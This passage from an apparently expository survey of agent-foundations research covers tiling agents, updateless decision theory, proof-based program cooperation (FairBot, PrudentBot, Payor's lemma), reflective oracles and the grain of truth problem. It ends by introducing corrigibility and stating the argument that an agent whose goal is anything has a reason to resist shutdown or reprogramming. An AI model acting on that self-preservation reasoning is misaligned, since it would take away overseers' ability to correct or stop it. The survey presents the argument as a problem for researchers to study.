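The new Bot gets past the obstacle by requiring less. To conclude that every program in the chain will accept the chocolate, one has to assume that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, and Bot still can't prove that. As an example of the trust it lacks, Payor notes that the new Bot rejects a program that accepts Y on finding a proof that Y is provably certified, although such a program ought to be just as safe. He calls his solution brittle because it depends on being able to add an extra layer of "provably" just before another search for proofs. He hopes that the principle is broad, rather than one that works here only because the successor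 searches for proofs in the same way as Bot. He would prefer to derive such a definition from a theory, perhaps one that drew on parametric polymorphism.

### A theorem about expected utility

In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because results about probabilities look strong enough and the tricks they need are less suspicious. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any agent tiles.

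Demski and colleagues did so for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average, but an agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent has no such reason, because it already pays.

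The theory has two versions. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, which fixes its response to every possible observation. A tiling theorem is then easy to prove, assuming only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends on the agent's behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore just as good. But the agent makes only one decision, so the theorem doesn't involve an earlier decision-maker trusting a later one.

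UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while still uncertain about the others. This suits the Vingean Principle better but can lead to bad coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button on two occasions, and forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably presses red on the other occasion, it will press red.

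A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such traps. One version simply assumes that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good response by response, and Demski and colleagues find that this assumption does too much of the work. Their main theorem instead uses five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't install a further self-modification.
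- Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as only pretending to, if it would give the new response anyway.
- The agent is certain that the response it would choose by considering the second observation alone also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- The agent is certain that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.
- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response my calculation picks" as from the particular response that is in fact best.

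Suppose a robot could solder its own circuits so that it will turn left at the next junction. By the second assumption, this is worth as much as taking a harmless action, such as waving the soldering iron, and then choosing to turn left. That can't be worth more than the best available pair of a harmless action now and a turn at the junction. By the fifth assumption, the robot expects at least as much if it takes the best harmless action now and later makes the turn picked by the calculation of the best pair. By the third, its ordinary way of choosing will pick the same turn, and by the fourth, it already knows it will choose that way. Soldering is therefore no better than the best harmless action, even if the robot doesn't know which way it will turn.

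Demski and colleagues present the proof as a sketch and criticise it themselves. The fifth assumption is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, which they call almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, which leads to the self-reference paradoxes that Christiano and his co-authors had to work around. A more realistic agent would use something like logical induction, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent consults its earliest beliefs.

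### Weaker assumptions and stable distrust

A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, weakens some of these assumptions. It drops the special class of self-modifications that always work and lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses the fifth assumption. If the agent undervalues its own future calculation by at most some amount ε, self-modification can look at most ε better than the alternatives. For a suitable agent that learns from the rewards it receives, the average size of this error shrinks to zero.

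The learning version needs another condition, roughly that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. Suppose action A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the other response, and B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whatever the other response is. But if choosing A goes with the worse response and choosing B with the better one, A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8. *Tiling Without Omniscience* proposes replacing the condition either with a weaker one that the agent can check, though the agent must then settle for less than the best policy, or with an obligation to explore.

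These theorems assume that coordination does not fail. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) studies cases where it does. It treats an agent at different times as several players in a game, defines a version of Nash equilibrium for them, and gives an example in which they punish one another in a stable pattern. The red and green buttons are a small example of how this can happen. Each press of the red button is sensible given the other press, but the agent loses $5 by distrusting itself. An agent can therefore have no reason to change any single choice and still be one that nobody should want to copy, so tiling alone does not make an agent good.

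### Descent from the problem

The newer results draw little on the 2013 constructions. None of them uses the infinite sequence of theories, and parametric polymorphism appears only in Payor's hopes for a better theory. Payor credits his idea to someone called Giles, who proposed it 13 years earlier, before the 2013 paper. Eisenstat's theorem relies on logical induction. Demski and colleagues trace their approach to work by Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen during a MIRI internship, and their notion of fairness to a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky. They take the problem and the Vingean Principle from the 2013 paper.

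The constructions therefore count as replaced, at least for Demski, who in 2024 knew of nobody else still working on tiling. The case as a whole is incomplete, because no known agent with limited computing power can, without assuming in advance that its own judgement is sound, approve an endless series of successors that it can't predict. In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski reported that he had many ideas for the next tiling theorem but found it difficult to settle on an achievable one. His project for MATS, a research training programme, uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, to study when the first should trust the second.

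## Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

Löb's theorem, which in tiling stops an agent from proving that a copy of itself is safe, also allows two programs that have never interacted to prove that they will cooperate. Researchers found this by studying the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If they play only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

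In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know they are both rational should cooperate. He reasoned that because they are in the same position, they should reach the same decision, just as two good students adding the same numbers get the same total. Critics doubt that knowing the other player is similar is enough to justify cooperating. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested modelling the players as programs that exchange source code before the game, though he still thought cooperation was irrational.

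Researchers who took up this version wanted a program that would cooperate with itself and with other suitable partners, without requiring them to be exact copies of it. They also wanted it to be unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

### Cooperating with exact copies

The first two properties are easy to get. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz did so in 2004. Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, because each earns 2, while any other program earns at most 1 against CliqueBot. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), program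 equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs in any game, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

However, adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot makes both copies defect, and so does translating one of them from Python into C++. A list of acceptable partners would help a little, but the programmer would have to decide in advance which programs to include. A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy whatever it does, but two programs that do this simulate each other forever.

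### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves is true. What two FairBots do against each other is less obvious, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all of them either predicted that both would defect or gave an invalid argument that both would cooperate.

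Vladimir Slepnev proved that two FairBots with the same text cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues give a proof that also works when the texts differ. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
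2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. With step 1, this means that PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The result depends on what FairBot does by default. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects will defect against a copy of itself, by the same argument. Two FairBots can also cooperate while using different formal systems. If one assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both systems include PA.

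Critch uses FairBot to criticise causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms. What one prints has no effect on the other, so by this standard it should print "defect" and earn 3. But no program can earn 3 against a FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put him in hospital for a small chance of spreading further, but it didn't. This can be described as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting his friends.

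PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating with an opponent only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

DefectBot fails the first condition, so PrudentBot and DefectBot both defect and earn 1. CooperateBot meets the first condition but fails the second, because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and earns 3.

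FairBot meets the second condition. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, which is false and which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves the same of PrudentBot. Löb's theorem applies as it did to two FairBots, so both programs cooperate and each earns 2. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy for the same reason. It needs PA+1 for the second condition because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

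### From two tricks to a class of agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. Whether a modal agent cooperates depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves against the agent itself and against certain simpler modal agents. One can write this dependence as a formula in provability logic, which uses the symbol □ for "it is provable that" and ignores the details of arithmetic. FairBot's formula is □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot). When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other, but a fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one solution.

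One can calculate the solution level by level. At each level, □S is true if S is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □S is true there for every S, and even "PA is inconsistent" is true. From level 1 on, "PA is consistent" is true. After finitely many levels the moves stop changing, and the agents play the final ones. The table gives the first-named program's move, then its opponent's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

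| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot changes its move only at level 2. Its second condition is □(if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot). The "if" clause is false at level 0, which makes the statement in brackets true there. That statement first fails at level 1, so the full condition, with the □, first fails at level 2. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote a program to check its results.

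The class also allows general theorems. One is that a modal agent's moves depend only on how its opponent behaves, not on how its opponent's code is written, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent. Another is that if a modal agent looks only at its opponent's moves against itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. PA proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the agent can't distinguish the two. This is why PrudentBot has to consider a third program.

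But the theory doesn't identify a best modal agent. If two modal agents behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with sufficiently slow variants of FairBot. Barasz and colleagues doubted that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no formal way to exclude it. They claimed only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible.

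Modal agents also have problems in other games, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Ordinary players can reach an equilibrium by each tossing a coin. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that modal agents have no equilibrium in this game, even if each player picks an agent at random, because for any finite set of agents on one side, some agent on the other side beats them all.

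### Limited proof searches

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, find nothing and then defect. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters. Ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it, so he proved a bounded version.

Suppose p(k) is a statement about the number k, and a formal system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f grows fast enough. The required growth rate depends on how many characters it takes to prove that a given proof exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the length of the given proof in a well-designed system, in which case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is about the number of characters needed to write k. For two identical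 FairBots, f(k) is k itself, so they cooperate if k is large enough.

A second theorem covers programs that differ. Critch calls a program fair if, roughly, it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. The maximum proof length is the program's own limit k plus an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's text. If the allowance increases fast enough, any two fair programs with large enough limits cooperate. Under the same assumption about proof lengths, an allowance slightly above six times the square of the opponent's length is enough. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that is just over 6 million characters.

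Fairness is a criterion for cooperation, but it does not guarantee safety, because CooperateBot is also fair. The theorem also gives no figure for "large enough" or for how long the search takes. A program that tried every 100-character string from a 50-character alphabet would have to check about 10¹⁷⁰ strings.

### Simulation with an escape

Proofs about an opponent may be infeasible if it is, for example, a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to simulation and found a way to stop the endless regress. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

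When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. Every program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 runs, including the player's own run and 19 nested simulations. Fewer than 1 per cent of chains contain 100 or more simulations.

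The drawback is that the program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates 5 per cent of the time, so DefectBot earns 1.1 on average and the program earns 0.95. More generally, if an opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q and the opponent earns 1.1 + 0.9q on average. The opponent does best by always cooperating, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium.

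Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. He showed how to convert other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way, so the simulation approach has its own general theory. The method works badly with more than two players. With three players and ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end.

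In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examines whether different kinds of programs can cooperate with one another. Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot plays against a proof-based one with a limited proof search, which cooperates if it proves that its opponent is certain to cooperate. If the proof-based program cooperates, the ε-grounded one is certain to cooperate too, either outright or by copying. Finding a proof that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate would therefore make that conclusion true, and by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, a large enough search will find such a proof.

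### Payor's lemma

In February 2023 Critch published a shorter route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It relies on a lemma of James Payor's: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that the group cooperates if its cooperation is provable. The lemma then concerns a group whose members cooperate once they have proved that the group is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

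1. x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because an "if" sentence with a true conclusion is true.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 now has a proof, so the group is provably trustworthy.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

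Löb's theorem would also give x directly from line 4, but proving the theorem requires a specially constructed self-referential sentence. Critch counts about 18 lines in a proof of group cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

For two players, the lemma suggests a program that cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". This means working through the opponent's reasoning while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether the program cooperates, the answer is yes. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, presents this as a new FairBot that is easier to reason about. Kripke frames are diagrams of possible worlds, and the levels in the table are a simple case. In these diagrams, the proof that two of the new programs cooperate with each other goes two worlds deep, compared with four for the original FairBot.

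In fact the two programs are the same agent. Let A be the statement that the new program cooperates and B the statement that its opponent does, so that A is equivalent to □(□A → B). If □B holds, then so does □(□A → B), and the new program cooperates. Conversely, suppose it cooperates. Since A is equivalent to a claim that something is provable, A implies □A, and therefore □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. So the new program cooperates exactly when its opponent provably cooperates, which is FairBot's rule. Readers of Critch's post worked this out in 2023, and a correction to the March post appeared in July 2026.

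*Is there only one FairBot?* then asked whether every unexploitable modal agent that cooperates with itself, and considers no third program, must be FairBot. A commenter working with Anthropic's Claude found that it need not be. One counterexample cooperates if it is provable that its opponent's cooperation is provable. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because PA+1 is too weak to prove that the program defects against DefectBot.

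Nobody has found an equally simple version of PrudentBot. The March post's author suggested one that considers how its opponent would respond to a proof that the bot cooperates and to a proof that it defects. He soon found that it could cooperate with FairBot only by assuming consistency both inside and outside this hypothetical reasoning, which he considered a fatal flaw.

### Cooperation under uncertainty

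Payor's lemma may matter more for reasoners that use probabilities. Let □x now mean that a reasoner gives x a probability above 90 per cent. The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that if □ holds of an implication and its premise, it also holds of the conclusion. But a reasoner can give the implication and the premise 91 per cent each and the conclusion only 82 per cent. Line 2 of Payor's proof needs only the weaker rule that a statement is at least as probable as anything that provably implies it. Demski used this rule to prove a probabilistic version of the lemma in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (March 2023).

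Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025) explains the difference in terms of trust and belief. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that its proofs of x are reliable only if it can prove x, so trust and belief amount to the same thing. With probabilities the two can differ, since a forecaster can be confident that her forecasts are accurate while giving rain a probability of 10 per cent. Demski also warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can be fragile. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, but a more general agent, which looks for the action with the best provable consequences, may or may not cooperate depending on whether it uses PA or PA+1. He hoped for a similar agent based on Payor's lemma and probabilities, but didn't yet know how to define it.

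### Generalised or replaced

Later programs have replaced CliqueBot, but they are still designed to reach the equilibrium that Tennenholtz defined for it. Two theories that grew directly out of FairBot generalise it. FairBot is one of the modal agents and, in its bounded form, one of Critch's fair programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from Slepnev's proof, and Critch set out to find a version of the paper's results for real computers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to derive cooperation between programs. For two players, Payor's lemma reformulates FairBot, though it could replace FairBot if the probabilistic version succeeds.

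Oesterheld's programs are an alternative to FairBot, since they use a different mechanism and their theory comes from repeated games. Neither theory has a criterion for the best program to submit. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to FairBot because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, but they assumed this preference rather than deriving it from their theory.

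## Reflective oracles: agents that can model agents like themselves

FairBot and PrudentBot read their opponent's code. People usually can't do that and have to learn how others behave by watching them. In the standard Bayesian account, a player in a repeated game starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might use, updates them after every round, and plays the best reply to what it believes. But the others are learning in the same way, so each player has to predict players who are predicting it.

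### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, provided each initially gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This probability, however small, is the "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

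*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It considers the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever, along with the strategy that never defects first. Whichever of these a player expects to face, its best reply is also in the class, so this small class works.

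Once tit for tat is added, the class does not always contain a player's best response. Suppose a patient player is almost sure that its opponent will defect from round 6 onwards, but thinks it might be playing tit for tat. The player should defect in round 6. If the opponent cooperates in that round, it must be playing tit for tat, and the player should go back to cooperating, which leads to one bad round and then mutual cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because tit for tat never defects first and the others never return to cooperating.

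AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the same problem on a larger scale. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives each an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule, then plans much as Shannon's chess program does, except that it averages over the environment's possible moves instead of assuming the worst. In any computable environment, its predictions become accurate for the actions it actually takes. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other. Adding more hypotheses usually doesn't help, because an agent that reasons about the longer list is harder to compute than anything on it.

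### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Prediction can fail even without learning. Suppose two programs play matching pennies, with the first trying to match the second, and each can predict the other exactly. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails. But then the first would choose tails too, and so on, so no pair of definite choices is consistent.

Computability theorists often study such problems by giving programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers yes-or-no questions of some fixed kind. An oracle for the halting problem would be no use here. It would let a program predict ordinary programs, but not programs that consult the oracle too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that can cope with its own users. Programs may toss coins, and they can ask the oracle: "Does program M output 1 with a probability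 greater than p?" M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it meets three conditions:

- It always answers yes if the probability is greater than p.
- It always answers no if the probability is less than p.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of a yes.

M may also run forever without any output. Suppose it outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle answers every question about M as if the probability of a 1 were a single number between 0.3 and 0.5, inclusive. A program can estimate this number by asking questions that each halve the possible range, and ten questions locate it to within a thousandth.

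The third condition prevents a paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any constant answer would be wrong, because M would always output 0 if the oracle always answered yes, and always output 1 if it always answered no. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. M then outputs 1 with probability one half, the one case where the oracle may answer at random. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time.

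An oracle's answer about one program can affect what countless others do, so it isn't obvious that a single oracle can satisfy all these conditions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can by using two infinite tables. One gives the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question, and the other gives each program's probability of outputting 1. Each table determines corrections to the other. When a program's probability equals the threshold p in a question, any probability of a yes is acceptable, so the correction gives a set of tables instead of a single one. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair of tables needs no correction, and this pair describes a reflective oracle.

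### How the agents choose

An agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by asking the oracle one question. It writes a program that simulates the world once with each action and records the resulting utilities, u₀ and u₁, which lie between 0 and 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(u₁ − u₀), and the agent asks the oracle whether the program's overall probability of outputting 1 exceeds ½. A yes means that action 1 is at least as good on average, and a no means that action 0 is. The simulated world may contain other agents of the same kind, but the simulations don't regress forever because each of those agents also just asks the oracle one question.

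Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, although their model of the world doesn't separate the other players from the rest of the environment. In matching pennies, the oracle gives each player either answer with equal probability, so each player in effect tosses a coin, which is the game's usual equilibrium. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

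These agents defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas two FairBots would cooperate. The oracle lets the agents predict each other, but they still choose by causal decision theory, under which defecting is the better choice.

### A class that contains its own best replies

The 2015 paper dealt with games played once. Leike and colleagues extended the idea to learning. They fix a reflective oracle and consider every environment that a program with access to it could generate, which includes all computable environments. They show that a program with the oracle can compute a Bayesian mixture over this class and an optimal policy for any environment in it. An agent that plans with the mixture is therefore no harder to compute than its hypotheses, and a world containing several such agents is one of those hypotheses. This solves the grain of truth problem for a very large class of environments.

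Earlier theorems had suggested that it couldn't be done. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that no class of strategies can meet a certain set of attractive conditions. One condition is that for every strategy that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that never takes an action the first would take with little or no probability. The new class doesn't meet this condition, because one of its strategies goes through the list of all programs, one per round, and uses the oracle to do the opposite of what each program would do, so no deterministic program in the class can imitate it forever.

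Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle in 2001. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. If someone adds a tiny random amount to the payoffs, a tie has probability zero, so the players stop randomising. Then they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, reply that payoffs in their setting can't be arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can produce exact ties. Each player's mixture includes programs that sometimes never finish, and the oracle can assign their missing outputs so that the player expects the same payoff from heads and tails.

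The same paper, whose authors include Leike and Taylor, fills a gap in the 2016 paper, which had not fully proved that its class satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The new proof implies that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium.

If they don't know the game, they may not. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players start with dogmatic beliefs about matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, the other always plays heads, and each is almost certain that if it deviates, it will earn nothing from then on. The player who wins when the coins differ wins only a third of the rounds. It could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but its beliefs keep it from experimenting.

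Thompson sampling removes this difficulty. The player picks one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, instead of averaging over them all. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. This makes it try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. If all the players do this, then for any margin ε, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply approaches 1, even in a game they didn't know. But Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that the players may end up always defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is also an equilibrium.

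### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues found one that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. The program can't compute how close its guesses are at any stage.

1. Number all the possible questions. At stage k, consider only the first k of them, and allow only answers whose chance of a yes is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
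2. Run the programs mentioned in those questions for k steps, using the proposed answers. Reject the proposal if the results already contradict it.
3. Extend a surviving proposal to stage k + 1. If no extension survives, go back and try another.

Some line of proposals continues forever because a reflective oracle exists, and each stage has finitely many proposals, so the program eventually stops revising its choice at any given stage. The result also implies that no single program can solve the halting problem whichever reflective oracle it is given, even though the oracles seem to reveal what programs do.

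Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nobody has shown the same for AIXI itself. So a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle is, as far as anyone knows, easier to approximate than the original, and it can also reason about agents like itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world. Solomonoff's predictor could instead treat the actions as part of the sequence it has to predict, but Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in a world whose only rule is that each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of the rule. Those sequences are uncomputable, and it is an open question whether the agent would ever produce one. Adjusting the predictor so that its probabilities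 always add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic worlds. The oracle version avoids the problem because the agent's actions come from a program among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this version "perhaps underappreciated". It still assumes unlimited computation, and they don't know how it would treat improvements to its own program.

Elliot Catt and co-authors had proposed another variant, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. Their argument that it learns to act optimally assumed that its own policy is among those it considers possible, but they didn't construct a class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct one.

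*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely at Google, extends this work to agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because part of the description covers both. An agent that prefers short programs therefore expects others to resemble it somewhat, so its own choice is evidence about theirs. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where the 2015 agents would defect, because the new agents follow evidential decision theory, which favours the action that, taken as evidence, predicts the best outcome.

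These agents also converge to a kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. The proof requires a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues provide it in two ways, one of which uses reflective oracles, a construction they call a "landmark".

### Which oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They can both keep left, both keep right or both toss a coin. Each of these is a Nash equilibrium, and each is produced by some reflective oracle. The drivers coordinate only because they consult the same oracle, so the theory assumes the shared expectation that a critic of game theory would want explained. Wyeth and colleagues need this assumption for their convergence results, but concede that it is hard to see how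 to justify it. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

Programs that never halt leave even more room for arbitrary choices. The oracle can assign them any outputs, so any probability distribution over sequences is computable with a suitably chosen reflective oracle. These outputs could even encode the answers to the halting problem. They also enter the mixture that a Bayesian agent uses for prediction, although they have no connection to how simple the programs are.

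Meulemans and colleagues object to this and propose a different oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture and leaves out programs that never finish. All the agents must share the same prior, and they can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether more than one oracle is possible even once the prior is fixed. They present their oracle as an alternative to the original, with different advantages.

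How much the arbitrariness matters depends on the use. The theory can't be used to predict which side of the road the drivers will choose, and Nash's theorem has the same limitation. But the main theorems about equilibrium hold for every reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues note that the invented outputs don't stop a predictor from becoming accurate in environments whose programs always produce an output.

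This case counts as generalised. The 2015 definition is a criterion that many oracles satisfy, and it later solved a problem from economics that the paper introducing it hadn't addressed. The later papers use the definition itself, so its influence is easy to trace. It also influenced logical induction, through Taylor.

The reflective oracle is a well-established tool among people who study relatives of AIXI, but they are a small and overlapping group; Hutter co-authored all three of the 2025 papers. Demski avoids reflective oracles in his work on tiling. Wyeth and colleagues leave open how central or unique they are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

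## Corrigibility: a list of properties that no agreed construction meets

Reflective oracles have an exact definition, and mathematicians have proved that they exist. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. Researchers have had a short list of desired properties for it since 2015, but they disagree about whether any construction meets them all. Work on corrigibility is still at the second step of the four-step route.

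Corrigibility is difficult to achieve because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent has a similar reason to resist changes to its goal, since an agent whose goal is to fetch coffee will fetch less of it once someone has reprogrammed it to make tea.

### An agent with a shutdown button

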